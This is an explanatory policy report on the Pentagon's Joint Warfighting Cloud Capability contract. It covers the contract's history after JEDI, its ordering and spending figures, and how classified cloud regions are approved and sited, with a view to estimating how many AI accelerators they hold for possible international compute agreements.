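# The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract and military AI computing inside commercial cloud companies

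## Why the US military rents computing from four companies, and why anyone would count it

The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) is a contract under which the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War by the present administration) buys cloud computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The department announced the awards in December 2022, with a combined ceiling of $9 billion. All four companies are hyperscalers, which run cloud data centers on a global scale, and their ordinary business is commercial. Under JWCC they also sell computing for data that the government classifies as secret or top secret. That work runs in classified regions, which are groups of data centers that the government has approved to hold such data and that stay off the public internet. Some of the machines there contain chips built for artificial intelligence, but there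 is no public count of them.

### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider rents out computers that customers reach over a network, using as much storage and processing as they need and paying for what they use. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) rulebook for military offices that use commercial clouds, describes three forms of this service. With "infrastructure as a service," the customer gets bare computing capacity and installs its own operating systems and programs. With "platform as a service," the provider also manages the operating system, and with "software as a service," it supplies a finished application. In all three cases, when the work runs in a provider's own data center, the provider is responsible for the physical machines. A military office is buying the use of those machines and may never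 need to know how many there are.

One reason for the Pentagon to rent computing was the state of its existing systems. *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, a 2021 paper by Jake Harrington of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institution, described them as old, expensive to maintain, often unable to exchange data and unable to analyze the volume of data coming in. The department also wanted AI throughout its work, from personnel offices to weapons, which requires computing capacity that can grow quickly. Harrington did not claim that renting is cheaper, and a heavy user can pay more in fees than it saves by not building its own systems. But the provider keeps replacing its hardware with newer models, which is a real advantage for AI chips.

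Cloud providers group their data centers into regions. AWS's *Global infrastructure* defines a region as a physical location that contains several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with their own backup power and network connections. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones can be up to 60 miles apart. This separation lets one zone keep running through a flood or power failure that stops another, while copies of data in different zones stay synchronized with a delay of a few milliseconds. A region therefore usually spans more than one campus, which makes it harder to inspect in person.

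### Accelerators and the H100-equivalent

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Training and running a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, most of which do not depend on one another's results, so an accelerator can do a great many of them at once. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of AI progress, gives this as the reason accelerators are far more effective at AI work than the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* describes how the large AI developers use large numbers of them for research, for training and for serving their products.

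Counting chips one by one gives a poor measure of capacity, because a recent chip may do several times the work of an older one. The research group Epoch AI therefore converts them all into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The method, set out in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, is to take the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divide it by the same figure for the H100, and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3 times an H100, so for a million of them:

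1,000,000 chips × 2.3 = 2,300,000 H100-equivalents

The unit is based on chips' specifications, and chips in real use fall short of them by differing amounts. The number of chips is also uncertain. Manufacturers do not consistently disclose their sales, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue, prices and press reports, and the high end of most of its estimates is about twice the low end. It has least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium, which matters here because Amazon is one of the four JWCC companies.

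Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and the stock has grown since. Because the estimate counts chips sold, regardless of where they are installed, it probably already includes accelerators in classified regions, but the sales data doesn't identify them.

### Grades of data

The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. It calls these grades impact levels (ILs), and the current scale skips 1 and 3. "Controlled" information in the table is unclassified material that the government still restricts.

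| Grade | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information that is not controlled, including material already released to the public |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret |
| Top secret | Outside the scale; other Pentagon policies apply |

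Under long-standing US rules, information is secret if its disclosure could seriously damage national security, and top secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. DISA assesses each provider's service against the requirements for a level and grants a provisional authorization if it passes. Other military offices can then rely on that authorization instead of repeating the whole assessment. AWS tells its defense customers that this saves time.

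For counting chips, the step from IL5 to IL6 matters most. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* explains that at IL6 the provider must use dedicated infrastructure, physically separate from that of any customer outside the federal government. Civilian federal agencies may share this infrastructure with the military, separated only by software. A count of accelerators in the classified regions would therefore be only a rough guide to how much AI computing the armed forces use. It would miss the accelerators that military offices use to run AI models on unclassified data at IL4 or IL5, and it might include some used by non-military agencies.

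### From one vendor to four

The Pentagon first tried to buy its cloud from a single company. In September 2017 the deputy secretary of defense called for one cloud solution for the whole department, according to a 2019 briefing by the Congressional Research Service. The resulting contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure or JEDI, was worth up to $10 billion over a decade. Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle submitted bids. By April 2019 only Amazon and Microsoft were left, and some analysts expected Amazon to win, partly because it already met the security requirements for hosting classified data. In October 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft.

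Oracle had gone to court over its exclusion before the contract was even awarded, and kept losing. Amazon sued in November 2019. *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft* (Nix and Capaccio, 2021) summarizes Amazon's claim that the Pentagon had overlooked failings in Microsoft's bid because President Trump regarded Amazon's co-founder, Jeff Bezos, as a political enemy. The Pentagon denied this. In February 2020 a federal judge, Patricia Campbell-Smith, ordered a halt to the contract and told Amazon to post $42 million in case the order turned out to be wrongful, according to DW's *Amazon wins order to halt billion-dollar military contract* (2020). The Pentagon then re-evaluated the bids and stayed with Microsoft, as Fortune (2020) reported that September.

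It remains unsettled whether politics decided the award. The Pentagon's inspector general found no evidence of improper influence. But the White House had limited access to witnesses, and Copp and O'Brien (2022), in *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*, noted that the inspector general could not determine the extent of the administration's dealings with the officials who made the decision. In April 2021 Campbell-Smith refused to dismiss the part of Amazon's suit that the government and Microsoft had challenged, and the litigation continued.

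On July 6, 2021, the Pentagon cancelled JEDI. The official reason, given in the Department of Defense's *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract*, was that the department's needs had changed and the industry had advanced. John Sherman, then the department's acting chief information officer, told Nix and Capaccio that the prospect of endless litigation had not been the main reason. Harrington gave the lawsuits more weight and wrote that the Pentagon expected further delay after the April ruling. Both accounts can be true, because the dispute had lasted long enough for the original requirements to become dated.

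The same day, the Pentagon announced the replacement, JWCC, as a contract for several vendors. At first it named only Microsoft and AWS as capable of the work, but before the end of 2021 it also invited Google and Oracle to compete. It had hoped to finish by April 2022 but announced its selections on December 7, choosing all four companies (Demarest, 2022, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*). Sherman stressed two gains over the department's existing clouds: one contract now covered unclassified, secret and top-secret work, and the military could buy directly from the providers instead of through a reseller (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*).

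Having four suppliers helps the Pentagon negotiate better prices and makes it less dependent on any one company's technology. It can also switch to another provider if one fails, though CSIS cautioned that this works only for software written to run on both clouds. But the move from JEDI to JWCC makes it harder to find out how much hardware the contract uses, because that information is now split among four competitors, while one company would have held it for all of JEDI's classified work.

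### Why a count might matter

How many accelerators do the classified regions hold, and could anyone count them separately from commercial ones? A separate count could be useful to the US government, which might want to know how much AI computing it can use for its most sensitive work. An international agreement on AI would be a more demanding use for the count.

Proposals for such agreements would often require states to limit their computing capacity or declare how much they have. One state has at least some hope of counting another's accelerators, because they are physical objects that come from a small number of manufacturers and, in large numbers, need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. Trained models are harder to count because they are files that someone can copy in secret.

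That hope is weakest for classified regions. Their networks are closed, their buildings admit only people with government approval, and their security rules are meant to keep out visitors such as foreign inspectors. How much this matters depends on the share of American accelerators they hold. If it is one in a thousand, a declaration that left those regions out would still be very nearly right. If it is one in ten, the omission could exceed the entire stock of many countries, and the other parties would also have to consider whether the share might grow once an agreement made commercial sites easier to see. The share therefore has to be estimated before anyone can judge whether the gap is tolerable, or address the harder question of how an outsider might check a declared figure.

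As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits AI computing capacity or obliges states to declare it. Hopes for a global approach to AI safety depend on the United States and China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and the two governments have so far agreed on little. Before their leaders met in Washington in September, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the meeting produced no binding agreement on AI. The two governments did agree on talks about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for communicating about it, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About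 AI* (2026).

In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions that involve AI. Neither government has explained how that will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The pledge covers who makes decisions and doesn't address how many chips either side owns.

More ambitious proposals continue to appear. In October, Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will reject any deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. If that is right, a workable deal would depend on how the two countries compare, and each would have reason to ask how much computing the other has in total, including at classified sites, before signing.

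## What the contract buys and how much has been ordered

JWCC fixes prices and ordering rules but not the amount of computing the Pentagon rents, which each military office decides for itself. The terms appear in a partly redacted public copy of AWS's contract, Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022). Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon office, awarded the contract, and DISA took over its administration in January 2023. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle each hold a separate contract, but all four share one spending limit.

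### Contract lines

Each purchase under JWCC is called a task order. Every charge on a task order falls under a numbered contract line, and the main lines correspond to the data's classification level.

| Line | What an office can buy |
|---|---|
| 0001 | Unclassified cloud services (IL2, IL4 and IL5) |
| 0002 | Support for unclassified services |
| 0003 | Secret cloud services, including IL6 |
| 0004 | Support for secret services |
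| 0005 | Top-secret cloud services |
| 0006 | Support for top-secret services |

The top-secret lines also cover compartmented information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs, each open only to people approved for it. Six more lines offer the same services and support, with labor paid by the hour. The rest are mainly for travel, program management and a 1% fee on orders that military offices outside DISA place themselves.

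Because of this structure, each company's invoices already separate secret and top-secret charges from unclassified ones. But each line covers a broad range of purchases. Support includes advice, help desks, training and documentation. The service lines include storage, databases and accelerators, as well as "tactical edge" equipment, meaning computing hardware for use in the field. A charge on the secret line may therefore be for accelerator time in a classified region or for a portable computer on a ship.

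### Prices and billing

Each company keeps a JWCC catalog of services and prices, and no price may be higher than in its commercial catalog. It bills once a month for what the office has used:

charge = unit price × amount consumed

A bill alone does not show how many accelerators were running at once. If an accelerator costs $5 an hour, an office that runs eight for 100 hours owes $4,000, and so does an office that runs 80 for 10 hours.

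The government can stop using a service at any time without penalty. Each line of an order has a spending limit, and the company must warn the contracting officer when charges reach 75% of it and stop work when they reach 100%.

Commercial customers that need many accelerators often reserve them for a year or more. Under JWCC, the Pentagon does not accept such reservations if they could outlast the task order, and the companies may not list them in their catalogs. An order under the standard terms therefore does not reserve a particular block of machines. The Pentagon left open the possibility of allowing these reservations in individual orders later.

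The hardware behind an order can also change. A company may add services to its catalog, including ones that run on newer accelerators. Each new service must first have a security authorization, a price no higher than its commercial price, and license terms the Pentagon has already approved.

### The ceiling and the minimum

The four companies share the $9 billion ceiling, so $8 billion in orders for AWS would leave $1 billion for the other three. The limit is easy to misread in procurement databases. HigherGov's *HC105023D0005*, a commercial copy of the federal records on AWS's contract, lists the full $9 billion, and HigherGov's *HC105023D0002* lists slightly more for Google. Adding the four companies' entries would give about $36 billion, four times the real limit.

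The ceiling is also a spending limit, and the Pentagon committed no money toward it at the time of award. It would commit money only through individual orders, according to the award notice reproduced in AFCEA's *Amazon Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract*. The Pentagon guaranteed each company one order worth at least $100,000 over the life of the contract. DISA placed the first orders in March 2023, for up to $3.8 million with each company, according to Defense Daily's *DISA Awards Initial Task Orders Under $9 Billion Enterprise Cloud Program*.

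### The ordering period and the second option

Military offices could place orders from December 8, 2022 to December 7, 2025. The Pentagon could then extend the contract twice by one year, to December 7, 2026 and December 7, 2027. It must have used the first extension, because several offices placed orders in 2026 and the contract forbids new orders after it expires.

As of December 5, 2026, three days before the second extension would begin, there is no public confirmation that the Pentagon has exercised it. HigherGov's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC)* lists December 2027 as the end of the ordering period, but it already gave that date in June 2025, before the first extension had begun, so the listing doesn't show that the second has been exercised.

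A better reason to expect the extension is the Air Force order in HigherGov's *HC105023D0005-FA872626FB004*, which can run until December 7, 2028. An order may run for at most a year after the contract expires, apart from a short extension of services, so that is the latest date possible if the Pentagon uses both extensions. The officials who wrote the order evidently expected the Pentagon to use both. Another reason is that the replacement contract is not ready. If the Pentagon let JWCC lapse anyway, existing orders would continue under the same terms, but offices could not place new ones.

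### Order values and obligations

Published totals for JWCC range from about $1 billion to more than $4 billion, mainly because some count the value of orders and others count obligations. An order's value usually covers everything the office placing it might buy over several years, including years it has not yet committed to. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, and the Pentagon makes these commitments in installments.

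An order's announced value, potential value and obligated amount can differ widely. According to HigherGov's *HC105023D0005-W519TC25FA004*, the Pentagon announced one Army order with AWS in November 2024 as a contract worth $158.3 million. By September 2025, the order's potential value with all options was $886.2 million, and the Army had obligated $59.7 million, or about 7% of the potential value.

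JWCC orders passed $200 million in total by August 2023. Defense Daily reported about 80 orders worth more than $640 million by July 2024, and the total was almost $1 billion that August. In 2025 George Lamb, a cloud official in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, put the total at $2.7 billion, according to MeriTalk (2025). Perez reported that Byron Stephenson of DISA later said orders had exceeded $3.9 billion as of the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. A single order from the last days of that fiscal year, worth up to $846.1 million, may explain much of the increase.

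Obligations have grown more slowly. HigherGov put them at $353.6 million in June 2025. By September 2026 they had reached about $1 billion, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract*, which used data from GovTribe, another procurement database. AWS had 55% of that ($564 million) and Microsoft 28% ($291 million), while Google and Oracle shared the remaining 17%.

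HigherGov listed $791.9 million in obligations to AWS in August 2026, $228 million more than GovTribe listed a month later. There is no public explanation for the difference. With HigherGov's figure for AWS and GovTribe's for the other companies, the total would be about $1.25 billion, and AWS's share would be 63%.

More recent HigherGov figures put the potential value of AWS's orders at $4.33 billion in August 2026 and Google's at $84.1 million in July. HigherGov's *HC105023D0004* lists Oracle's at $269.3 million in November 2025. These add up to about $4.7 billion without Microsoft. Orders could therefore use up more than half of the ceiling, while obligations are 11% to 14% of it.

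Obligations are a better guide than order values to how much computing the military has used, though they also include labor and support. Order values reflect what offices think they may need. Neither directly measures installed hardware, because a provider has to build capacity before customers arrive and may have more machines than current orders pay for.

### How much of it is classified

Lamb also gave the only public breakdown by classification. He attributed about 50% of the $2.7 billion to unclassified work, 30% to classified (presumably secret) work and 10% to top-secret work. The shares add up to 90%, which leaves $270 million unexplained. Lamb may have rounded heavily or left out orders that span several levels.

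| Share of the $2.7 billion | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unclassified, 50% | $1.35 billion |
| Secret, 30% | $810 million |
| Top secret, 10% | $270 million |
| Not accounted for, 10% | $270 million |

Secret and top-secret work therefore made up at least 40% of the value of orders, and 50% if all of the missing money was classified. If the same shares held for obligations, the Pentagon would have committed between $400 million and $625 million to classified cloud services under JWCC by September 2026. This estimate is rough because the shares come from spoken remarks about an earlier total, and money on classified orders may be used up faster or slower than money on unclassified ones. The estimate covers all cloud services, so only part of the money paid for accelerators.

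### Orders on the public record

Four AWS orders have a combined potential value of about $2.6 billion, or 60% of the company's JWCC total. HigherGov's records show how much each order had received as of the last update.

| Customer and start date | Data covered | Potential value | Obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, November 2024 | IL4 to IL6 | $886.2 million | $59.7 million (September 2025) |
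| Advana, September 2025 | Not stated | $846.1 million | $9.4 million (September 2025) |
| Air Force, January 2026 | Unclassified and classified | $458.5 million | $41.9 million (January 2026) |
| Missile Defense Agency, April 2026 | IL5 to top secret | $397.6 million | $14.0 million (August 2026) |

Advana is the Pentagon's platform for pooling and analyzing its own data. The low obligation in HigherGov's *HC105023D0005-HC105025F0064* dates from the day after the order began, so it is a first installment. The Air Force figure is just as early. That order supports Cloud One, which supplies cloud computing to Air Force units and for years ran outside JWCC. The order appears to be the award that Washington Technology's *AWS lands $581M sole source deal under Air Force Cloud One program* (2026) valued at $581.3 million. The company, program, month and end date match, but the amounts differ by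 $123 million, and the reason is not public.

JWCC's rules normally give all four companies a chance to compete for each order, but these four orders each drew only one bid. The Army's order was for AWS services by name, so no other company could have filled it. In such cases an office chooses its cloud before it asks for bids, often because its software already runs there. ExecutiveBiz's *Microsoft Secures $70M JWCC Contract From Army* reports that Microsoft was also the only bidder for a $69.5 million Army order that runs to October 2028. In April 2025, Oracle announced an Army order for computing and storage from IL2 to IL6 but did not give its value (Oracle, 2025).

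The Navy has spread its orders more widely. In December 2025 it announced orders with Google and Oracle. *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders for Google Cloud* (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025) describes them as covering data up to IL6 and "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. The services include generative AI. In June 2026 the Navy's cloud office, Neptune, announced one order with each of the four companies in a release on DVIDS, the military's media service. It expects larger discounts from combining the Navy's purchases from each company in one order, and a clearer view of the Navy's cloud spending. The Navy published no dollar values in either announcement.

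A smaller Navy order is more informative about secret computing because it covers nothing else. HigherGov's *HC105023D0005 N6523625FE047* records a one-year purchase of AWS services at IL6 from July 2025, for up to $7.5 million. The Navy obligated $5 million of that at the start. Most other public orders that reach IL6 also cover unclassified data, without a published breakdown. The Army's $886.2 million, for example, could be mostly unclassified or mostly secret.

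The Missile Defense Agency's order with AWS is the clearest public example of an order that covers top-secret work. The requirement, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026), covers data from IL5 through secret to top-secret compartmented. The services include AI and machine learning as well as ordinary computing, storage and databases, and their uses include research and testing for new missile defenses. The requirement does not specify how much of the AI work is top secret or which chips it needs.

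The agency had obligated $14.0 million by August 2026, four months into the order, according to HigherGov's *HC105023D0005-HC105026F0010*. Even if all of that went to top-secret services, it would be small compared with the $270 million that Lamb attributed to top-secret orders a year earlier. Most of those orders are either not public or not recognizable as top secret from their public descriptions. The Pentagon can also withhold the details of an award for up to 90 days for security reasons.

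### The successor

DISA is already replacing JWCC with two contracts under the name Unified Cloud Marketplace. One of them, Core, takes over JWCC's role, and the larger cloud companies will compete for it. Core has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over a five-year base period and one five-year option. Spread evenly over ten years, that is $2.16 billion a year, compared with $1.8 billion a year for JWCC's five-year ceiling. Obligations under JWCC have averaged about $300 million a year, so the new ceiling is a poor predictor of how much the Pentagon will buy.

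The draft work statement that DISA published in May 2026 put more emphasis on AI, computing in the field and moving data between networks of different classification, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The final solicitation followed on September 8. MeriTalk reported that Core is open to any US-based hyperscaler and will serve customers across the federal government, whereas only military contracting officers can place orders under JWCC. Spending totals for Core could therefore mix military and civilian purchases, which would make them a weaker guide to military use than JWCC totals.

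The second contract, Premier, is for other providers, including companies that rent out computing infrastructure on a smaller scale than the hyperscalers and new firms that do not yet have a security authorization. DISA expects to ask for bids in early 2027 and make awards in the third quarter of that year. If providers that specialize in AI computing win places, counting chips only at the four current companies would leave theirs out.

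Bids for Core were due on October 6, 2026, and no award is publicly known as of early December. The schedule has slipped since August 2025, when a DISA official planned to issue the solicitation between January and March 2026 and expected an award soon after October, according to an earlier MeriTalk report. JWCC took almost 13 months from solicitation to award. At the same pace, DISA would award Core around the end of September 2027, about two months before the last possible date for new JWCC orders.

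### Other routes to classified cloud

Even a complete list of JWCC orders would leave out much of the government's classified computing. The intelligence agencies buy through their own contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) awarded in November 2020 to the four JWCC companies and IBM. The contract can run up to 15 years, and the CIA indicated before the award that it could be worth tens of billions of dollars. The agencies do not publish their orders, so C2E has no public totals like those for JWCC.

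Top-secret work accounted for just 10% of the JWCC orders in Lamb's breakdown, even though it was at first the only kind for which the Pentagon required its offices to use JWCC. C2E may help explain this. Some of the largest users of top-secret data, such as the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, belong to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. They can buy through C2E, and those purchases would not appear in JWCC's figures.

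Secret and unclassified work has had even more ways around the contract. MeriTalk reported that Lamb, at the 2025 conference where he gave his breakdown, said he could measure what came through JWCC but that "there's a lot more out there." New cloud deals for such work had to include a path to JWCC, but offices did not have to switch immediately. DISA also runs a private cloud, Stratus, and ten data centers in the United States and overseas. Any accelerators there would also be military AI computing, but they would not be in a hyperscaler's classified region.

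## What makes a cloud region classified

A classified region is a group of data centers that the US government has approved for secret or top-secret data. Its machines are separate from the provider's other clouds, and users can reach them only through closed government networks or approved private circuits. No single public rule contains this definition, so readers have to assemble it from the rules on approval, hardware and networks. The Department of Defense's pre-award *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* leaves the meaning of "classified infrastructure" to a separate security plan.

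### Who gives the approval

DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), which sets the rules for providers, states that a provisional authorization applies to one particular service, not to the company or the building. No region is therefore authorized as a whole, and a provider can have approval for a database in its secret region while a new AI service there is still awaiting approval.

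The building needs a facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors' handling of classified information. DCSA can clear a data center only once a government contract calls for classified work there, and DISA cannot authorize a service at IL6 until the building has its clearance. So a company needs a government contract before it can get a secret region approved, though an older contract will do. JWCC also required each company to hold at least an interim top-secret facility clearance on the day of the award.

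DISA's guide covers services only up to the secret level. Top-secret services under JWCC must follow Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' policy for approving computer systems, as well as Pentagon rules. Special access programs have their own officials, who can ask for more evidence for each job. DISA's catalog of authorized services is therefore an incomplete list of classified cloud services. It also does not show how many machines deliver each service, because the authorization is the same regardless of the number.

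The approval also covers location. Unless an official allows otherwise, military data that is not on a military site must stay in the United States or its outlying areas. Each provider must give its government customer a list of the places where the data could be and keep it up to date.

### Networks

IL6 services need dedicated infrastructure, so only a company under contract to a federal department may offer them. Military users connect through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret communications, or through other approved circuits. Some civilian agencies have their own secret networks that link to SIPRNet. The corresponding network for top-secret work is the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS).

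Unclassified military clouds are less isolated than classified ones. Users can reach IL2 services over the ordinary internet. At IL4 and IL5, most military offices connect through NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which has guarded gateways to the internet.

A closed network can span continents, so where the military uses AI is poor evidence of where the chips are. JWCC requires access at every classification level from every continent except Antarctica. An officer in Germany with a SIPRNet terminal could therefore run a model on accelerators in the United States.

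### Cross-domain devices

Some data has to move in and out of classified regions, even though companies often call them "air-gapped." It passes through cross-domain devices, which control transfers between networks of different classification. Each transfer goes in one direction only and is automatically checked for anything harmful. Users of certain government-controlled accounts can overrule the checks and accept the risk. The devices must meet the National Security Agency's design rules, and a Pentagon risk committee must authorize them.

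What a device may carry depends on which part of the cloud it serves. Customers store data and run programs in the part the contract calls the production plane. The company runs the cloud from the management plane, which customers cannot enter.

| Part of the cloud | Transfers to a higher level | Transfers to a lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Production plane (customers) | Required | Required |
| Management plane (company) | Required | Not required |

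When a company fixes a security flaw in its commercial cloud, it sends the fix up through the management-plane device and installs it in the secret region. A military analyst might send public satellite images up through the production-plane device, study them alongside secret reports, and later send an unclassified summary back down.

The contract does not require a way for management data to move from classified regions to less classified systems, so a company's commercial monitoring system may receive no live information about the machines in its classified regions. The company can still count the chips it buys and delivers to those regions, but it may need another way to get usage figures out.

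The management-plane devices were due no later than the classified services. The customer devices could follow up to 180 days later, so a secret region could open before its users had this way of moving data between levels.

### Delivery deadlines and siting rules

The contract set a delivery deadline and a minimum number of data centers for each level. The deadlines below run from the contract's start on December 8, 2022.

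| Level | Services due | Data centers at delivery | Data centers by June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | At award | 2 | 3 |
| Secret | Within 60 days (February 2023) | 2 | 3 |
| Top secret | Within 180 days (June 2023) | 2 | 3 |

These minimums apply to each company. At least two of the three data centers at each level must be 400 or more miles apart in a straight line and draw on separate power grids. Both must be within US customs territory, which means the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. DISA's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Quality Assurance Surveillance Plan* (2021), as updated three months before the award, repeats these rules and adds a more ambitious goal of two data centers in every region, with the regions at least 400 miles apart.

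Sixty days is too short to build a data center, so a company could meet the deadline for secret-level services only if it already had suitable buildings or was close to finishing them. This may be one reason the Pentagon at first considered only AWS and Microsoft capable of the work. The deadlines required companies to deliver the services and the paperwork for authorizing them. Military offices could not use a service until it was authorized, but a late authorization does not prove that the company missed its deadline.

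The rules also imply a rough minimum number of classified data centers. The four companies together would need 12 sites if each company put its secret and top-secret machines at the same three sites, or 24 if each kept the two levels apart. The rules set no minimum size for a site, so a small server room might qualify.

Data centers at the same classification level must be able to take over from one another, and each company has to show DISA at least once a year that it can lose one without lasting harm to government work. This requires spare machines. A provider with three equal data centers can normally use only two-thirds of its total capacity if it wants to keep running at full strength after losing one. Classified regions may therefore hold noticeably more accelerators than their customers use.

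It is unclear whether every company met the siting rule on time. AWS opened its first secret region in 2017, according to The Washington Times (2025). The availability zones in an AWS region are at most 60 miles apart, so two data centers 400 miles apart must belong to different regions. But AWS only announced a second secret region, Secret-West, in June 2025, a year after the deadline. Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025) reported that the company planned to open it by the end of that year. There is no public explanation, but AWS may have had another secret site that it did not sell as a region, or the Pentagon may have relaxed the rule.

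### What each company offers

AWS has been doing classified cloud work the longest of the four companies. Amazon dates its first classified work to 2014 and its approval at every US classification level to 2017. The other three companies also have classified clouds, though the products differ in form. The table lists opening and announcement dates, except for Google, where it lists the date the company announced its authorization.

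| Company | Secret | Top secret |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | First region opened in 2017; Secret-West announced in June 2025 | First region opened in 2014; second announced in December 2021 |
| Microsoft | Azure Government Secret | Azure Government Top Secret, generally available since August 2021 |
| Google | Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped version | The same product, authorized by April 2024 |
| Oracle | National Security Regions | National Security Regions |

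Google's product differs from the others. It is a self-contained set of hardware and software that runs with no connection to Google's main cloud. Customers can have it installed in their own buildings, so a search for large Google campuses with a classified section could miss much of what Google supplies.

### Classified chips and military chips

A count of classified accelerators would differ from a count of military ones, because the first depends on where a chip is and the second on who uses it. In an invented example, a secret region holds 10,000 accelerators, of which the armed forces use 6,000 on average and intelligence agencies and contractors use the rest. The armed forces also use 5,000 accelerators in an unclassified IL5 cloud. The classified count is then 10,000 and the military count is 11,000.

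Classified count: 6,000 + 4,000 = 10,000

Military count: 6,000 + 5,000 = 11,000

The two totals are close, but only 6,000 chips appear in both. The classified count is easier to define because an accelerator stays in an approved room until someone removes it, while the customer using it may change from hour to hour. Counting military use of shared machines therefore requires averaging usage records over some period.

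The table applies both tests to the cases where the answer is least obvious.

| Case | In a classified count? | In a military count? |
|---|---|---|
| IL5 cloud | No | Yes, for the military's share of use |
| AWS's secret cloud for contractors | Yes | Depends on whether contractors' weapons work is military |
| Intelligence agencies' top-secret cloud | Yes | Only the defense agencies' share |
| Secret cloud for nuclear weapons work | Yes | Not if "military" means the Defense Department |
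| Isolated racks on a military base | Yes, if approved for classified data, but not as part of a region | Yes |
| Portable field devices | Yes, if approved for classified data, but not as part of a region | Yes |

**IL5** clouds hold unclassified data, so their chips belong in a count of military computing but not of classified computing. They can look classified from outside because some serve only the military, and DISA expects those to keep working if the Pentagon disconnects from the internet during a conflict. Other IL5 clouds also serve civilian agencies and contractors, so only part of their computing counts as military.

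In June 2026 AWS opened its secret cloud to defense contractors and research institutions for classified work on systems they own. Until then, they generally had to build and run their own computers for such work. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) reported that the service should cut the time to set up a classified system from months to days. Northrop Grumman, which makes military aircraft and missiles, was the first customer.

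The service's customers are not government offices, but it has DISA's IL6 authorization and runs in AWS's existing Secret-East region, and Amazon describes it as the same infrastructure that the military relies on. Counting the region's chips once for the government and again for contractors would therefore inflate the total. AWS says the secret cloud also serves intelligence and civilian agencies. It is not public whether a contractor's programs ever run on the same physical servers as the military's.

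The service could also make the trend misleading. If Northrop Grumman retires some of its own classified machines and rents the same amount of computing from AWS, the number of chips in classified regions may rise while the country's total classified capacity stays the same.

**Intelligence agencies.** The CIA's draft *C2E CSP Statement of Work* (2020) opened that contract to every US intelligence agency, and to other agencies and contractors with approval. Only some of these users belong to the Defense Department. Their systems may share a room with JWCC systems. A revised JWCC work statement covers secure facilities that hold classified systems for both JWCC and another agency, and requires a signed agreement between the security authorities involved. Counting every chip in such a room as military would include machines that serve the CIA or another civilian agency.

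The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear warheads, announced in June 2026 that it had set up a cloud with AWS for secret information about nuclear weapons and materials (NNSA, 2026). The cloud will host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, the department's program to apply AI to science. Its chips belong in a count of classified computing wherever AWS has put them. A count of military computing that covered only the Defense Department would leave them out, which another nuclear power would probably find hard to accept.

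A cloud provider can install a private copy of its cloud at a military site for the Pentagon. DISA treats this as a separate system that needs its own approval, even if the provider already has authorization for the same service elsewhere. Such installations, when classified, add to classified capacity but are not part of a hyperscaler's region, so they need a separate line in a full count.

The reverse arrangement, military equipment inside a commercial data center, is harder to spot. DISA can treat a locked room or cage there as if it were inside a base's fence if the equipment is for the military alone and meets rules on networks, guards and alarms. Locked cabinets may be enough for unclassified systems. Classified systems may need stronger protection, but they could also occupy one room of an otherwise commercial building. An inspector who labeled whole buildings as military or commercial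 would therefore mislabel these sites.

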